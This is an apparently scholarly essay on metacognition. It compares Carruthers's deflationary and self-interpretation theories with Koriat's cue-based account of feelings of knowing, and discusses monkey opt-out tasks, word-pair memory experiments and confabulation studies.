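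Hampton's 2009 paper suggests where the two sides might disagree. He describes several ways a monkey could assess its memory. It might try to retrieve the image and decide by how vivid it is, which is close to Carruthers's rule. It might try to recall the episode in which it saw the image. Or it might detect a "memory flag", which indicates that a memory is present but not what it contains. A monkey using a flag would be like a person with Hart's memory monitor.

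Carruthers's rule couldn't explain such a monkey's behaviour, because the monkey would have no image to put in place of X. If experimenters found that monkeys made good choices before retrieving any part of the image, a higher-order explanation would become more attractive. It still wouldn't be the only one, because the flag might simply make taking the test feel promising. As things stand, Hampton's results fit all of these mechanisms, and it is hard to name a monkey experiment that the higher-order explanation clearly fits better than Carruthers's. Le Pelley's kind of explanation is most convincing for tasks like the dolphin's, where the stimulus is present and the animal has a history of rewards with it, and least convincing for Hampton's task.

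### Is the gatekeeper itself a monitor?

Supporters of animal metacognition have accused Carruthers of describing monitoring under another name. His gatekeeper compares the strength of the products of first-order cognition and intervenes when they are too close in strength for the animal to act on safely. These critics say this is what they mean by metacognition.

If "higher-order" refers to function, this seems right. The gatekeeper regulates other processes, and so does whatever produces the macaque's appraisal of risk. Carruthers accepts that such processes are higher-order in this sense, but denies that they are higher-order in content. Carruthers and Williams compare them to the attentional system that picks out relevant things in the background. When someone hears her own name across a noisy room, this system has in some sense been monitoring her unattended perceptions. But it was checking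 what they were perceptions *of*, so we wouldn't say it had been thinking about the perceptions themselves.

The comparison works less well for the gatekeeper than for attention. The gatekeeper responds to how strong the macaque's beliefs and inclinations are, and their strength is not part of what they are about, such as a box of dots. Still, a process can respond to strength without representing it, just as a pair of scales tips towards the heavier pan without representing the weights. Showing that the gatekeeper represents the macaque's beliefs would require some reason to think that the signal it uses stands for their strength, beyond the fact that it compares them.

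Carruthers and Williams make a similar reply about memory. They argue that acting one way when it remembers and another way when it doesn't isn't enough to give a monkey even a simple kind of knowledge of its memory, because this is just what having a memory amounts to. A squirrel that remembers where it buried a nut goes there, and one that has forgotten goes looking, but this difference alone can't show that squirrels have views about their memories.

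Part of the disagreement is about how to define metacognition. Proust (2019) defends a kind of metacognition that doesn't require representing mental states, while Comstock (2019) thinks metacognition is conscious by definition. We can't find out what a monkey represents when it declines a test by choosing a definition.

### Parsimony and the premise that does the work

The deflationary argument appeals to parsimony. Animals that can do these tasks must have goals, some sensitivity to risk and beliefs about the task. If these are enough to explain why they opt out, we have no reason to credit them with beliefs about their own minds as well.

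Carruthers's argument doesn't depend on whether the animal infers anything from a cue. A monkey that takes the test because it clearly recalls the image doesn't have to infer from a cue that it remembers, yet Carruthers counts its decision as first-order because the decision rests on a memory of what was on the screen. Anna's judgment, which she reached by watching a recording of herself, was inferred but higher-order. So inference is neither necessary nor sufficient for a judgment to be first-order, and Carruthers's argument doesn't support the claim that a judgment is only a first-order heuristic because it comes from a cue.

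The argument depends on the claim that we can explain the behaviour without supposing that the animal represents any of its own mental states. This is a claim about what the evidence gives us reason to believe, and the supposition could be true even if we don't need it to explain the behaviour. Carruthers and Williams admit that monkeys might be aware of themselves as remembering or forgetting, but think that the experiments fail to show it.

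They offer further reasons to doubt that monkeys have this awareness, one of which is evolutionary. Humans depend heavily on learning, so if our ancestors had even a rudimentary ability to monitor their own knowledge, natural selection should have made us very good at it. But our knowledge judgments are only weakly accurate and develop late in childhood. This argument is suggestive, but if the available cues are poor, selection may not have been able to improve the judgments much.

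A better reason comes from an experiment on people. Carruthers predicted in 2014 that people who have difficulty representing mental states would still opt out sensibly but would be worse at judging their own uncertainty. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues tested this in 2019 with autistic and non-autistic adults, who did an opt-out task closely modelled on those used with monkeys and a task in which they reported their confidence in words. The autistic adults did as well as the others at opting out but worse at judging their confidence, and performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups. Mindreading ability (attributing mental states to others or oneself) correlated with performance on the confidence task but not on the opt-out task.

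These results make it less likely that opting out draws on the capacity people use to report confidence. But a near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a noisy measure of either ability would also reduce the correlation. Carruthers and Williams also note that there might be two separate forms of metacognition, only one of which involves mindreading, though they see little reason to believe in the form that doesn't.

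The experiment also shows the limits of their deflationary view. They treat the spoken confidence judgments as genuinely metacognitive, in line with Carruthers's wider theory that people know their own thoughts by applying mindreading to themselves. But they doubt participants' explanations for opting out. A participant may say she declined a trial because she was aware of being unsure, but people are poor at identifying the causes of their own behaviour, and her uncertainty could have caused her to decline whether or not she was aware of it. Still, when she says "I was unsure", she is talking about her own mind, even if she is wrong about why she declined.

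A deflationist could extend the view to what people say, and take "I'm 80% sure" to be only about Canberra. This is quite plausible for confidence in an answer, but harder to apply to a feeling of knowing, since someone who can't recall a name has no particular answer to assign a probability to. The deflationist might say that this person expects to do well on a multiple-choice test, or that it seems worthwhile to her to keep trying, as taking the test seems worthwhile to the monkey. That could explain why she spends longer on the question. But if she says that she knows the name, and can distinguish knowing it from being able to guess it, then she means more than that she expects to succeed.

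### Model-free metacognition

In 2022, Carruthers and Williams distinguished model-based metacognition, which uses at least a simplified model of one's own mind, from model-free metacognition, which represents some state or process in oneself without such a model. They still held that the usual behavioural tests provide no evidence that animals have the model-based kind, but they now accepted that many animals have some model-free metacognition.

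The change is clearest in what they say about ignorance. Monkeys that know food is in one of two places, but not which, will look before they choose. In 2019, Carruthers and Williams explained this by curiosity and similar motives, which they called questioning attitudes. The monkey is in a state with the content *where the food is*, which makes it search until it forms a belief that answers the question. They pointed out that pigeons will give up part of a reward to find out sooner whether it is coming, and that ten-month-old infants who see an object seem to pass through a wall will bang it on a surface. Few people would explain the behaviour of pigeons and infants by a belief that they lack knowledge. On this account, the failure to find an answer in memory triggers the question, but the animal doesn't represent the failure.

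In their 2022 paper, by contrast, Carruthers and Williams argue that curiosity and failed memory searches involve representations with the content *unknown*. They also argue that animals decide how much mental effort to make from a signal that represents how heavily they are using their executive resources, the limited capacities behind attention and working memory. Carruthers and Williams count both kinds of representation as metacognitive, though neither requires a concept of knowledge or of attention.

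This rules out the version of the deflationary premise on which a judgment is first-order whenever we can explain it without a concept of a mental state. In 2019, Carruthers and Williams already allowed that an animal could in principle represent its own cognition without concepts, just as it can see a colour without having a concept of it. By 2022 they thought this actually happens. The remaining version is that a judgment is first-order if explaining it requires no *representation* of a mental state, conceptual or not.

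*Unknown* may not be such a representation. Attached to the question of where the food is, it could amount to an instruction to keep looking, which would bring back the first-order account of 2019. But the food's location may be unknown to the monkey and known to the experimenter who hid it. So if the signal can be correct or incorrect at all, its correctness seems to depend on the monkey's state and not only on the food.

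## Koriat's view that metacognition is inference from cues

Psychologists who study human adults rarely need an opt-out symbol, because their participants can say how likely they are to remember something. Asher Koriat thinks people infer these judgments from cues, but he still regards the judgments as metacognitive.

### Three kinds of cue

Koriat's general theory, the cue-utilization framework, is a theory of judgments of learning. Suppose that a student has just studied the word pair "cow–milk" and has to say how likely she is to recall "milk" when she later sees "cow". Koriat divides the cues she could use into three classes:

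- **Intrinsic cues** are features of the material that make it look easy or hard to learn. Cows and milk go together, so this pair looks easier than "citizen–fox".
- **Extrinsic cues** concern the conditions of study and what the learner did, such as how many times she saw the pair or whether she formed a mental image of it.
- **Mnemonic cues** come from her own processing, such as how easily she took in the pair, how quickly "milk" came to mind or whether she recalled it on an earlier test.

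Intrinsic and extrinsic cues can affect a judgment in two ways. The student may apply a belief about memory, for example that related words are easier to remember or that studying a pair twice is better than studying it once. Or the pair may be easier to process because the words are related, and this ease may raise her rating without her thinking about why. Two students could therefore give "cow–milk" the same high rating because the words are related, one by applying a belief and the other because the pair felt easy. Mnemonic cues generally work in the second way, through an unconscious rule of thumb.

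A simple model shows how much the accuracy of a judgment depends on the validity of its cues, meaning how well they predict the later test. Let *J* be the judgment, *C* the cue and *R* later recall. If *J* is related to *R* only through *C*, and the relations are linear, the correlations multiply:

*r*(*J*, *R*) = *r*(*J*, *C*) × *r*(*C*, *R*).

Suppose a student's ratings correlate 0.8 with ease of processing. Her ratings will correlate 0.4 with recall if ease correlates 0.5 with recall, and −0.4 if ease correlates −0.5 with recall, although she uses ease in the same way in both cases.

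Koriat describes an experiment by Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz in which participants answered questions and predicted whether they would later recall their answers. They expected to be more likely to recall the answers they had produced quickly, but they were more likely to recall the ones that had taken longer. In another study, participants expected to remember common words better than rare ones, but did better with the rare ones on a recognition test.

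### Four experiments on word pairs

Koriat expected people to give extrinsic cues too little weight. He thinks people make judgments of learning mainly by comparing the items on a list, and so pay less attention to anything that helps them with the whole list.

In his first experiment, 32 students studied 50 pairs of Hebrew words for five seconds each, rated them and took a test. Half the students then repeated this with the same list. Overall, recall was 29 percentage points higher for easy pairs than for hard ones, and ratings were 35 points higher, so the students slightly overestimated the effect of difficulty. But the second round raised recall by 30 points and ratings by only 16. In a later experiment, increasing the study time from two seconds to eight raised recall by 10 points and ratings by 4.

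The difference between difficulty and repetition is a problem for direct access. If repetition had been the only factor, one could say that people read the strength of the memory accurately and convert it into a cautious rating. But if easy material and repeated study both raised ratings by strengthening the memory, this caution should have reduced the effect of difficulty too. (It did so a little in the experiment on study time, where difficulty made a difference of 51 points to recall and 42 to ratings, but the effect of study time shrank much more.)

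Koriat also cites an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan in which participants studied related word pairs until they had recalled them twice and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. They gave the related pairs higher ratings, but weeks later they recalled more of the unrelated ones. This doesn't quite rule out direct access, because the related pairs might have been stronger at first and then faded faster. Ratings made a day later did favour the unrelated pairs, as this explanation would predict. Koriat instead thinks that after a day people rely more on how easily they can retrieve the word, which is a better guide to later recall than how related the words are.

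His second experiment gave 24 students four rounds of study and testing with the same 70 pairs. In one respect their ratings got worse. Recall rose by about 40 points over the four rounds and ratings by about 28, so the students became increasingly underconfident. This happened even in a group that heard a tone after each wrong answer. But the students also became much better at distinguishing the pairs they would recall from the pairs they wouldn't:

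| Correlation across word pairs | First round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| A student's ratings with her own recall | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Another student's ratings with her recall | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Ratings with whether the words were related | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| One student's ratings with another's | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Koriat concludes that practice changed the basis of the ratings. At first the students relied mostly on whether the words were related, which anyone could see, so another student's ratings predicted a student's recall almost as well as her own did. By the fourth round they relied more on mnemonic cues, which differed from student to student. One was probably the result of the previous test, or how easily the word had come to mind then, since later ratings matched the previous test more closely than the next one.

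Koriat suggests that the students had privileged access to personal aspects of their learning. If so, the privilege may be modest, because an observer who had kept the previous test papers would also know which words each student had recalled. But the observer might not have learned everything from the papers. When Koriat divided each student's ratings into high and low, the ratings predicted the fourth test better than the third test did (0.97 against 0.87). This comparison is rough because the ratings and the test results divided the pairs at different points.

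Repeated study alone may not produce the improvement. In the third experiment, students saw some pairs two or three times before a single test, and their ratings predicted recall no better for these pairs than for pairs they had seen once. Koriat suspects that people improve mainly because taking a test gives them better cues.

### The accessibility model

Koriat had proposed a more specific theory of the feeling of knowing in 1993. According to his accessibility model, people have no knowledge of their memory beyond what they can retrieve from it. The feeling of knowing arises roughly as follows:

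1. A person searches for an answer, and various things come to mind, such as a first letter, a similar name or a memory of reading about the topic.
2. Some of these belong to the answer and others don't, but she has no direct way of telling which.
3. The more that comes to mind, and the more easily it comes, the stronger her feeling of knowing.
4. Most of what comes to mind is correct, so a strong feeling usually means that she will recognise the answer.

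Earlier psychologists had also suggested that partial recall produces the feeling of knowing, but Koriat thinks that their experiments begged the question. In one by Blake, participants had to report all three letters of a string they had studied, guessing if necessary. The more letters they got right, the more likely they were to feel that they would recognise the string. Since everyone reported three letters, Blake could measure partial recall only by how many were right. That doesn't explain how people's feelings could depend on whether their letters were right, which is much like the puzzle that partial recall was supposed to solve.

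In Koriat's own experiment, thirty students saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second each. After naming the colours of words for 18 seconds, they reported as many letters as they could and were allowed to leave gaps. They earned a point for each correct letter, but nothing for that string if any letter they reported was wrong. They then rated their chance of picking out the string from eight options, and tried to do so.

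The average rating was 18 out of 100 when students reported no letters, and 21, 40, 64 and 88 when they reported one, two, three and four. To separate the effect of wrong letters, Koriat compared reports with the same number of correct letters. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the feeling of knowing was higher for the report with more wrong letters, even though wrong letters tended to go with worse recognition. Twice, a student reported four wrong letters that were the whole of the previous string, and the average rating for these two reports was 90.

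If wrong letters raise the feeling of knowing, it may seem odd that the feeling predicts recognition at all. Let *c* be the number of correct letters, *w* the number of wrong ones and *R* success at recognition. A feeling that simply follows the total, *c* + *w*, varies with recognition according to

cov(*c* + *w*, *R*) = cov(*c*, *R*) + cov(*w*, *R*).

The first term on the right is positive and the second is negative, so the feeling is a useful guide as long as the first is larger in size. In the experiment, 89% of the letters that students reported were correct, and *c* had about three times the variance of *w*. The total therefore varied almost entirely with the number of correct letters. Ratings predicted recognition fairly well (gamma = 0.55), and the model can explain this without supposing that the students detected the string in memory.

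One result fits the model less well. When students reported four letters, their ratings averaged 89 if all four were right and 82 if some were wrong, so the ratings varied with correctness as well as with how much they reported. We would expect this if the students had some direct access to the string.

Koriat's explanation is that correct letters come to mind more easily. In a second experiment, with five-letter strings, students who reported a given number of letters generally started sooner when the letters were right. They also gave somewhat higher ratings when they started sooner (43 against 39). The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, as Koriat acknowledges. The experiment didn't manipulate how easily the letters came to mind.

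A third experiment used meanings instead of letters. Students learned the Hebrew translations of invented "Somali" words. When they couldn't recall a translation, they could say whether the word meant something good or bad, or abstain. Their average feeling-of-knowing rating was 50 when they chose correctly, 47 when they chose wrongly and 35 when they abstained. Again, the feeling seemed to depend more on having some information than on whether that information was right. But the ratings hardly predicted recognition, so the experiment supports the model's account of where the feeling comes from but not its account of why the feeling is accurate.

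### Common wrong answers and familiar questions

The accessibility model predicts that the feeling of knowing will mislead people when most of what comes to mind is wrong. Koriat had found such a case in 1976, when he asked participants to match English antonyms with antonyms in unrelated languages. Stronger feelings of knowing went with correct answers on items that most people got right, but with mistakes on items that most people got wrong.

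In 1995 Koriat examined general-knowledge questions that many people get wrong in the same way, such as by answering "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, reports that the correlation between feeling and knowledge could even be negative, meaning that the more convinced people were that they knew an answer, the less likely they were to know it. Hart's memory monitor could presumably make some mistakes, but it would be hard to say that it detects answers if it tended to respond more strongly when the answer was missing.

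Questions like these are unusual, and Koriat doesn't think people's feelings are generally so unreliable. They are useful because they separate two theories that make the same prediction for ordinary questions. When most of what comes to mind is correct, a feeling that depends on detecting the answer and one that depends on the amount of information will rise and fall together.

The feeling of knowing can also go wrong before anything has come to mind. Reder and Ritter (1992) gave people practice with arithmetic problems and had them decide very quickly whether they could retrieve an answer or would have to work it out. People tended to think they could retrieve the answer when they had often seen the numbers in the problem, even if the problem combined them in a new way. Familiarity with parts of the question had raised their feeling of knowing, although they had never learned the answer.

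This result is hard to explain if the feeling comes entirely from what the search brings up. Koriat and Ravit Levy-Sadot later combined the two explanations. They proposed that the familiarity of the question determines the feeling very early on. The amount of information that comes to mind can affect it a little later, but only if the question was familiar enough.

### Judgments from beliefs and judgments from feelings

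The two ways cues affect judgments of learning correspond to Koriat's distinction between information-based judgments, which people reach by reasoning, and experience-based judgments, which start from a feeling. Suppose an exam lets a student answer any eight of twelve questions. She might consider how long she spent on a topic and how recently she reviewed it, and conclude that she can probably write a good answer. If she starts writing and finds she has forgotten the details, she can choose another question.

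The same student may read a question about a famous person whose name is on the tip of her tongue, and simply feel that she knows the name. The cues behind this feeling come from how her thinking went rather than its content. It seems to her that she is sensing the name itself, but Koriat thinks this is only because she is unaware of the inference.

Koriat regards information-based judgments as ordinary reasoning, and doubts that metacognition would have attracted so much attention if it involved only these. This is slightly surprising, because a student who reasons about how well she has revised is thinking about her own knowledge. He seems more interested in how the feeling of knowing arises than in what makes a judgment higher-order.

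Some of his colleagues drew a more radical conclusion from the same research. Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby argued that metacognition and implicit memory, which influences people without their awareness, were too similar to be separate topics. Lynne Reder and Christian Schunn also considered metacognitive processes largely unconscious.

Koriat replies that the causes of the feeling of knowing are unconscious, but the feeling itself is conscious and people can use it to control what they do. He calls this a "crossover" between two modes of operation. An unconscious influence may change someone's behaviour without giving her any choice, whereas she can act on a feeling or ignore it. He cites research by Keith Thiede and John Dunlosky in which people's choices of what to restudy depended on their goals as well as their ratings of the items. Those who wanted to learn as many items as possible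 chose the ones they had rated lowest, while those who only wanted to learn a few chose ones they had rated higher.

### Where higher-order content could enter

Koriat's reply concerns consciousness and control, but his account also suggests where a judgment could acquire higher-order content. Suppose that someone can't recall the capital of Australia:

1. She searches her memory, which brings up "Sydney", the letter C and a picture of a parliament building.
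2. An unconscious process responds to how much has come to mind and how easily.
3. She feels that she knows the answer.
4. She judges that she has a 70% chance of recognising it.
5. She decides to keep trying.

The ease of a search is a fact about her own thinking, but the unconscious process could respond to ease without representing it, just as Carruthers's gatekeeper could respond to the strength of a belief without representing it. Koriat and Levy-Sadot do write that the system "so to speak, engages in a self-reflective inspection of its own operation". But even if the process did represent ease, it would be representing how the search was going, not whether she knows the capital.

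The judgment is a much better candidate for being higher-order. Koriat asked participants how likely they were to recall a word or recognise a string, so it is natural to read their answers as being about their own memories, however they arrived at those answers.

The feeling is harder to classify. If it is already a feeling *that she knows the capital*, it has higher-order content before she rates it numerically. If it is only a sense that something is close, it may acquire this content when she interprets it, or it may guide her search without representing any mental state, as Proust holds, building on Koriat's work. Koriat's experiments don't show which of these is right, because his participants reported their feelings as judgments about future recognition.

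Someone could object that all of this is first-order processing. An unconscious heuristic turns familiarity into a higher rating or a longer search, but that doesn't make it a heuristic about knowledge. A homeowner may install a motion-activated lamp in the garden to detect burglars, but the lamp responds only to movement. Likewise, a psychologist may find it useful to describe the heuristic as inferring what a person knows, but it responds only to familiarity.

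Koriat could accept this about the heuristic and say that the metacognitive part begins with the conscious feeling. That would explain why the process is not entirely unconscious, but it wouldn't show that the feeling has higher-order content. Thirst also has unconscious causes, and a thirsty person can decide not to drink, but it doesn't follow that her thirst represents the concentration of salt in her blood.

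A better reply starts from Koriat's point that people who realise that something irrelevant has affected their experience may correct for it or rely on something else. Someone who heard a question at a quiz last night can think that it sounds familiar only because of the quiz, and become less confident that she knows the answer. The obvious interpretation is that she is treating familiarity as evidence about her own knowledge, whereas the lamp can't discount movement in this way.

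Koriat thinks people seldom correct their feelings, and calls them "blind followers" of their intuitions. This limits the reply, but perhaps not by much. Someone who could discount a question's familiarity but notices no reason to do so presumably means the same thing by "I know it" as someone who does discount it. The reply is less convincing for someone who could never discount familiarity.

### Combining cues, and acting on them

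Koriat's framework allows several cues to affect a judgment at once, and recent research has examined how people combine them. Schulz, Bröder and colleagues (2026), in *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions*, review evidence that people roughly add them together. In the simplest version, with two cues *x*₁ and *x*₂,

*J* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂,

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the weights a person gives them. A high value on one cue can then make up for a low value on the other. In a 2018 study by Monika Undorf and colleagues, for example, participants gave higher ratings both to concrete words and to emotional ones, and about three-quarters of them used both cues in this way. Ratings also rise with the size of the print, although it has little or no effect on memory.

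Schulz and colleagues asked whether people combine cues in the same way when they decide what to study again. In their first experiment, 55 students saw 60 words and chose about half to restudy. Whether a word was concrete and whether it was emotional both influenced these choices. In a second experiment, the words differed in font format and in how common they were, and half the participants gave ratings while the others chose words to restudy. Only one of the two cues had an overall effect on the choices. Most people used both, but in different directions. Some tended to choose the kinds of words that received low ratings, and others the kinds that received high ratings.

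The effects on choices were also smaller than those on ratings. In Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments, by contrast, people's confidence almost completely determined which answers they volunteered. What people choose to restudy depends on more than how well they expect to remember it, since they may want to save effort or doubt that more study will help.

Koriat would expect people with different goals to use the same feeling in different ways. One student might restudy the words she thinks she is most likely to forget, while another concentrates on those she has almost learned. But a cue could also affect the choice without affecting any judgment about memory, for example if large print made a word look important. Schulz and colleagues collected ratings and choices from different people so that nobody would feel obliged to match her choices to her ratings. They therefore couldn't check whether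 each person's choices followed from her own memory judgments.

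## Carruthers's view that all knowledge of one's own thoughts is interpretation

Koriat explains how cues produce a feeling of knowing, but he says less about how a person gets from that feeling to the thought "I know this". Carruthers has a theory of that step. He explains monkeys' choices without attributing thoughts about thoughts to them, but he holds that people have such thoughts constantly and reach nearly all of them by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret other people.

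Gilbert Ryle had a similar idea in 1949. He wrote that we find out about ourselves in much the same ways as we find out about anyone else. Alex Byrne, who reviewed Carruthers's book *The Opacity of Mind* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Ryle also thought people could learn what they are thinking from their silent speech. Carruthers agrees, so on either view a person can learn that he is thinking about the weather without watching his own behaviour.

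### How the theory works

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, compared four accounts of how mindreading relates to knowledge of one's own mind. On three of them, people can introspect their attitudes, meaning states such as believing, intending or hoping that something is so. Carruthers defended the fourth, on which people know their own attitudes only by applying their mindreading to themselves. In his book he calls this account the interpretive sensory-access theory.

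According to the theory, Anna might find out that she intends to leave a party roughly as follows:

1. She sees the clock, pictures her bed, says "not another speech" to herself and feels bored. Her brain makes whatever she attends to available to many of its systems at once, including the mindreading system.
2. The mindreading system combines these inputs with information about her circumstances and recent behaviour, such as the fact that she has just fetched her coat.
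3. It applies concepts such as *intend* and *believe*, along with general principles about how people's minds affect what they do and say.
4. It produces a belief: "I intend to leave."

If Ben has been watching her, his mindreading system works the same way and produces the belief "Anna intends to leave". He has less evidence, because he can't hear her inner speech or see her mental images. Carruthers doesn't think this necessarily makes Ben less reliable, since extra evidence can also mislead.

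Carruthers thinks people have direct access to what they are seeing and hearing, to their bodily sensations and mental images, and to some feelings, such as a current feeling of wanting or liking something, but that they know their judgments, decisions, beliefs and intentions only by interpretation. In the book's preface, he concentrates on current thinking because almost everyone agrees that people know their stored beliefs through it. A feeling of familiarity would presumably be directly accessible, but the knowledge it seems to indicate would not.

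Anna doesn't notice herself interpreting. Carruthers, in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive …*, suggests that this is because the mindreading system uses two shortcuts:

- If someone thinks that she is in a mental state, then she is in it.
- If someone thinks that she is not in a mental state, then she is not in it.

When Ben makes an ambiguous remark, Anna's mindreading system may prompt her to consider what he meant, or whether he was lying. When the words are her own, the shortcuts lead her to accept the first interpretation without further thought. So on this theory, self-attributions will usually meet Rosenthal's non-inferential condition even though they are inferred. Carruthers still concludes that hardly any attitudes are conscious, so he evidently requires more of a conscious state than Rosenthal does.

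### Applying the theory to the capital of Australia

Suppose someone asks Anna for the capital of Australia, and "Canberra" comes to her at once in inner speech. Her mindreading system takes this prompt answer as input and produces the belief that she knows the capital. Ben would form the same belief about her if she said the name aloud.

Now suppose that no name comes. The question still sounds familiar, the letter C comes to mind, she pictures a parliament building, and she feels like trying a little longer. Her mindreading system may again produce the belief "I know it", this time from weaker evidence.

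In both cases Anna applies the concept of knowledge to herself. This gives Carruthers a simple argument that inference can't disqualify a judgment from being higher-order:

1. A thought is higher-order if it attributes a mental state to the thinker, using a concept of that state.
2. The thought "I know the capital of Australia" does this.
3. The way in which someone arrived at a thought doesn't change which concepts it contains.
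4. So the thought is higher-order even if she inferred it from cues.

The third premise fits the earlier case in which Ben and Anna both judged from Anna's face that she knew an answer. It would be strange if the concept of knowledge stopped being about knowledge when she applied it to herself on similar evidence.

One can accept this argument without accepting the rest of Carruthers's theory. Someone who thinks people know some of their beliefs directly can still agree that they know others by inference, and that both kinds of self-attribution use the same concepts. The theory adds a reason to think that ordinary knowledge judgments use these concepts, which is that the judgments come from the same system people use to work out what others know. The evidence for a shared system therefore matters even to someone who cares only about the content of these judgments.

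In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Fernández objected that he knows he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, although he has done nothing that he could interpret. Carruthers replied that when someone asks Fernández whether he believes this, Fernández searches his memory for whether there are clowns on Jupiter. The answer goes to the systems that produce speech and comes out as "There are none" or "I believe that there are none", depending on how the question was phrased. On this account, he then learns what he believes by hearing himself say it.

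If this is right, a person can say "I believe" before she has any belief about her beliefs. Anna's "I know it's Canberra" might likewise begin as only a thought about Canberra. That is a problem for anyone who treats such a sentence as proof of a higher-order thought. But the shortcut works only if memory supplies an answer to pass on. When Anna can't recall the name and still says "I know it", the words can't simply be a longer way of saying "Canberra". Feelings of knowing may therefore be better examples of self-interpretation than confident answers.

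### Confabulated reasons

Much of Carruthers's evidence comes from confabulation, in which people sincerely give false accounts of their own minds. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a well-known case in *Telling more than we can know* (1977). They asked shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone asked about it denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with a plausible theory, as an observer would.

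Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. The left half usually controls speech, but an experimenter can show such a patient a word so that only the right half receives it. One patient who saw the word "walk" this way got up. When the experimenter asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The half of his brain that produced this answer had no information about the instruction, so the answer seems to have been a guess based on his behaviour.

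In a study of what they call choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. In the other cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made, occasionally citing features that only the wrong face had.

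These experiments show that people sometimes interpret themselves without realising it, but not that they always do. The shoppers were wrong about the *cause* of their preference, but may still have known directly that they liked the stockings on the right. The participants with the photographs may have had only a slight preference, which they had forgotten by the time they explained it. The patient attributed a current intention to himself, so his case is closer to what Carruthers needs, but his brain was highly unusual.

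### Essays against one's own opinion

Carruthers relies more heavily on experiments with ordinary people and opinions that matter to them. In a typical one, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of it. The experimenter leads some of them to think they have little choice, perhaps by reminding them they have already agreed to take part. Others sign a form saying they are taking part freely. Afterwards, the students who think they had a choice report much weaker opposition, or even some support for the rise. The others don't change their reported views, although their essays are typically just as well argued.

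The students don't seem to have persuaded themselves. People feel bad when they freely argue against their own opinion, and the feeling fades once they report an opinion that fits the essay. But if the questionnaire first asks how important the issue is, students say it is unimportant, even if they rated it important a few weeks earlier. They then report as much opposition to the rise as ever.

Carruthers explains these results in three steps:

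1. The student's mindreading system represents her as having freely done something bad, which makes her feel bad.
2. She imagines the possible answers to the questionnaire and chooses the one that feels best.
3. She hears herself give the answer and takes it to be her opinion.

Carruthers argues that if she had direct access to her real opinion, she would realise that she was lying, and this should make her feel worse rather than better.

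Fernández replies that we don't attribute beliefs to strangers according to what would make us feel better about ourselves, so the students' mistakes might be peculiar to self-knowledge. In Carruthers's view, this objection mistakes where the interpretation happens. The bad feeling leads the student to give a certain answer, and she then interprets that answer as she would interpret anyone else's. Her evidence about what she believes is the answer, not the feeling.

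This reply is coherent, but the experiments mainly measure what students say. Carruthers's explanation includes the further claim that students come to believe what they say by hearing themselves say it, which the experimenters did not observe. The results are a bigger problem for the claim that people reliably know their own opinions than for the claim that they have a special way of knowing them.

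### Judging one's own memory and another person's

Experiments on knowledge judgments can test the theory more directly. If people use the same system to judge their own knowledge and other people's, an observer with the same cues should reach similar judgments and make similar mistakes.

In *The feeling of another person's knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993), people predicted whether they would recognise answers they had failed to recall, and observers made the same predictions about them. People predicted their own recognition better than the observers did. In Koriat's experiment with four rounds of study, students likewise gained an advantage in predicting their own recall once earlier tests had given them better cues.

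Neither result refutes Carruthers, because he agrees that people have more evidence about themselves. Byrne makes the related point that someone could be better at judging her own mind than other people's even if she always had to interpret it. Carruthers regards this as an open empirical question, but he rejects the stronger claim that other people can't normally challenge what we say about our own thoughts.

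*Metacognition and mindreading* (Asher Koriat and Rakefet Ackerman, 2010) reports a finding that is harder to explain. Students who study word pairs at their own pace usually expect to recall fewer of the pairs that took them longer, presumably because hard pairs take more effort. Koriat and Ackerman asked students to judge another student's learning as well as their own. The students also gave the other student lower ratings for pairs that had taken longer, but only if they had judged their own learning first.

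Koriat and Ackerman concluded that different processes underlie judgments of one's own learning and judgments of someone else's. On their account, a student bases ratings of her own learning on her experience of effort, without needing any belief about study time. By observing her own ratings, she can work out that longer study is a sign of poorer learning, and then apply this rule when judging someone else's learning.

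Carruthers could reply that his theory requires the same system but not the same inputs. A person struggling with a word pair feels an effort that someone watching her spend ten seconds on it doesn't feel. This reply seems fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a difference in evidence could explain almost any difference between the judgments. To find a real problem for the theory, experimenters would have to give an observer all the evidence the person herself has, including her feelings.

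A student who applies what she noticed about her own learning to another student has to think of both in the same terms, such as *has learned it* or *will remember it*. This is some evidence that she was already using these concepts when she judged her own learning, whether or not the same mechanism produced both judgments. The 2019 study of autistic and non-autistic adults supports a shared capacity with a different kind of evidence, since participants who were better at mindreading also tended to report their confidence more accurately.

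### A separate monitor for one's own thoughts

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a rival theory in *Mindreading* (2003). They think people have a monitoring mechanism that works only on their own minds. If Anna believes that Canberra is the capital, the mechanism takes this belief as input and produces the belief "I believe that Canberra is the capital". It doesn't need evidence about her behaviour.

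Nichols and Stich distinguish between detecting a mental state and reasoning about it. They use the monitoring mechanism to explain how people detect their own states, and mindreading to explain how people work out why they act as they do. This fits the stockings experiment well, because a shopper could detect her preference correctly and still have to guess at its cause.

Carruthers calls such accounts dual-method theories, because they hold that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes have direct access to their own thoughts. He objects that nobody has explained in a principled way when each method operates. Many confabulations concern everyday thoughts that people should have been paying attention to. If a monitor exists, it is hard to see why it so often fails to correct the interpretation.

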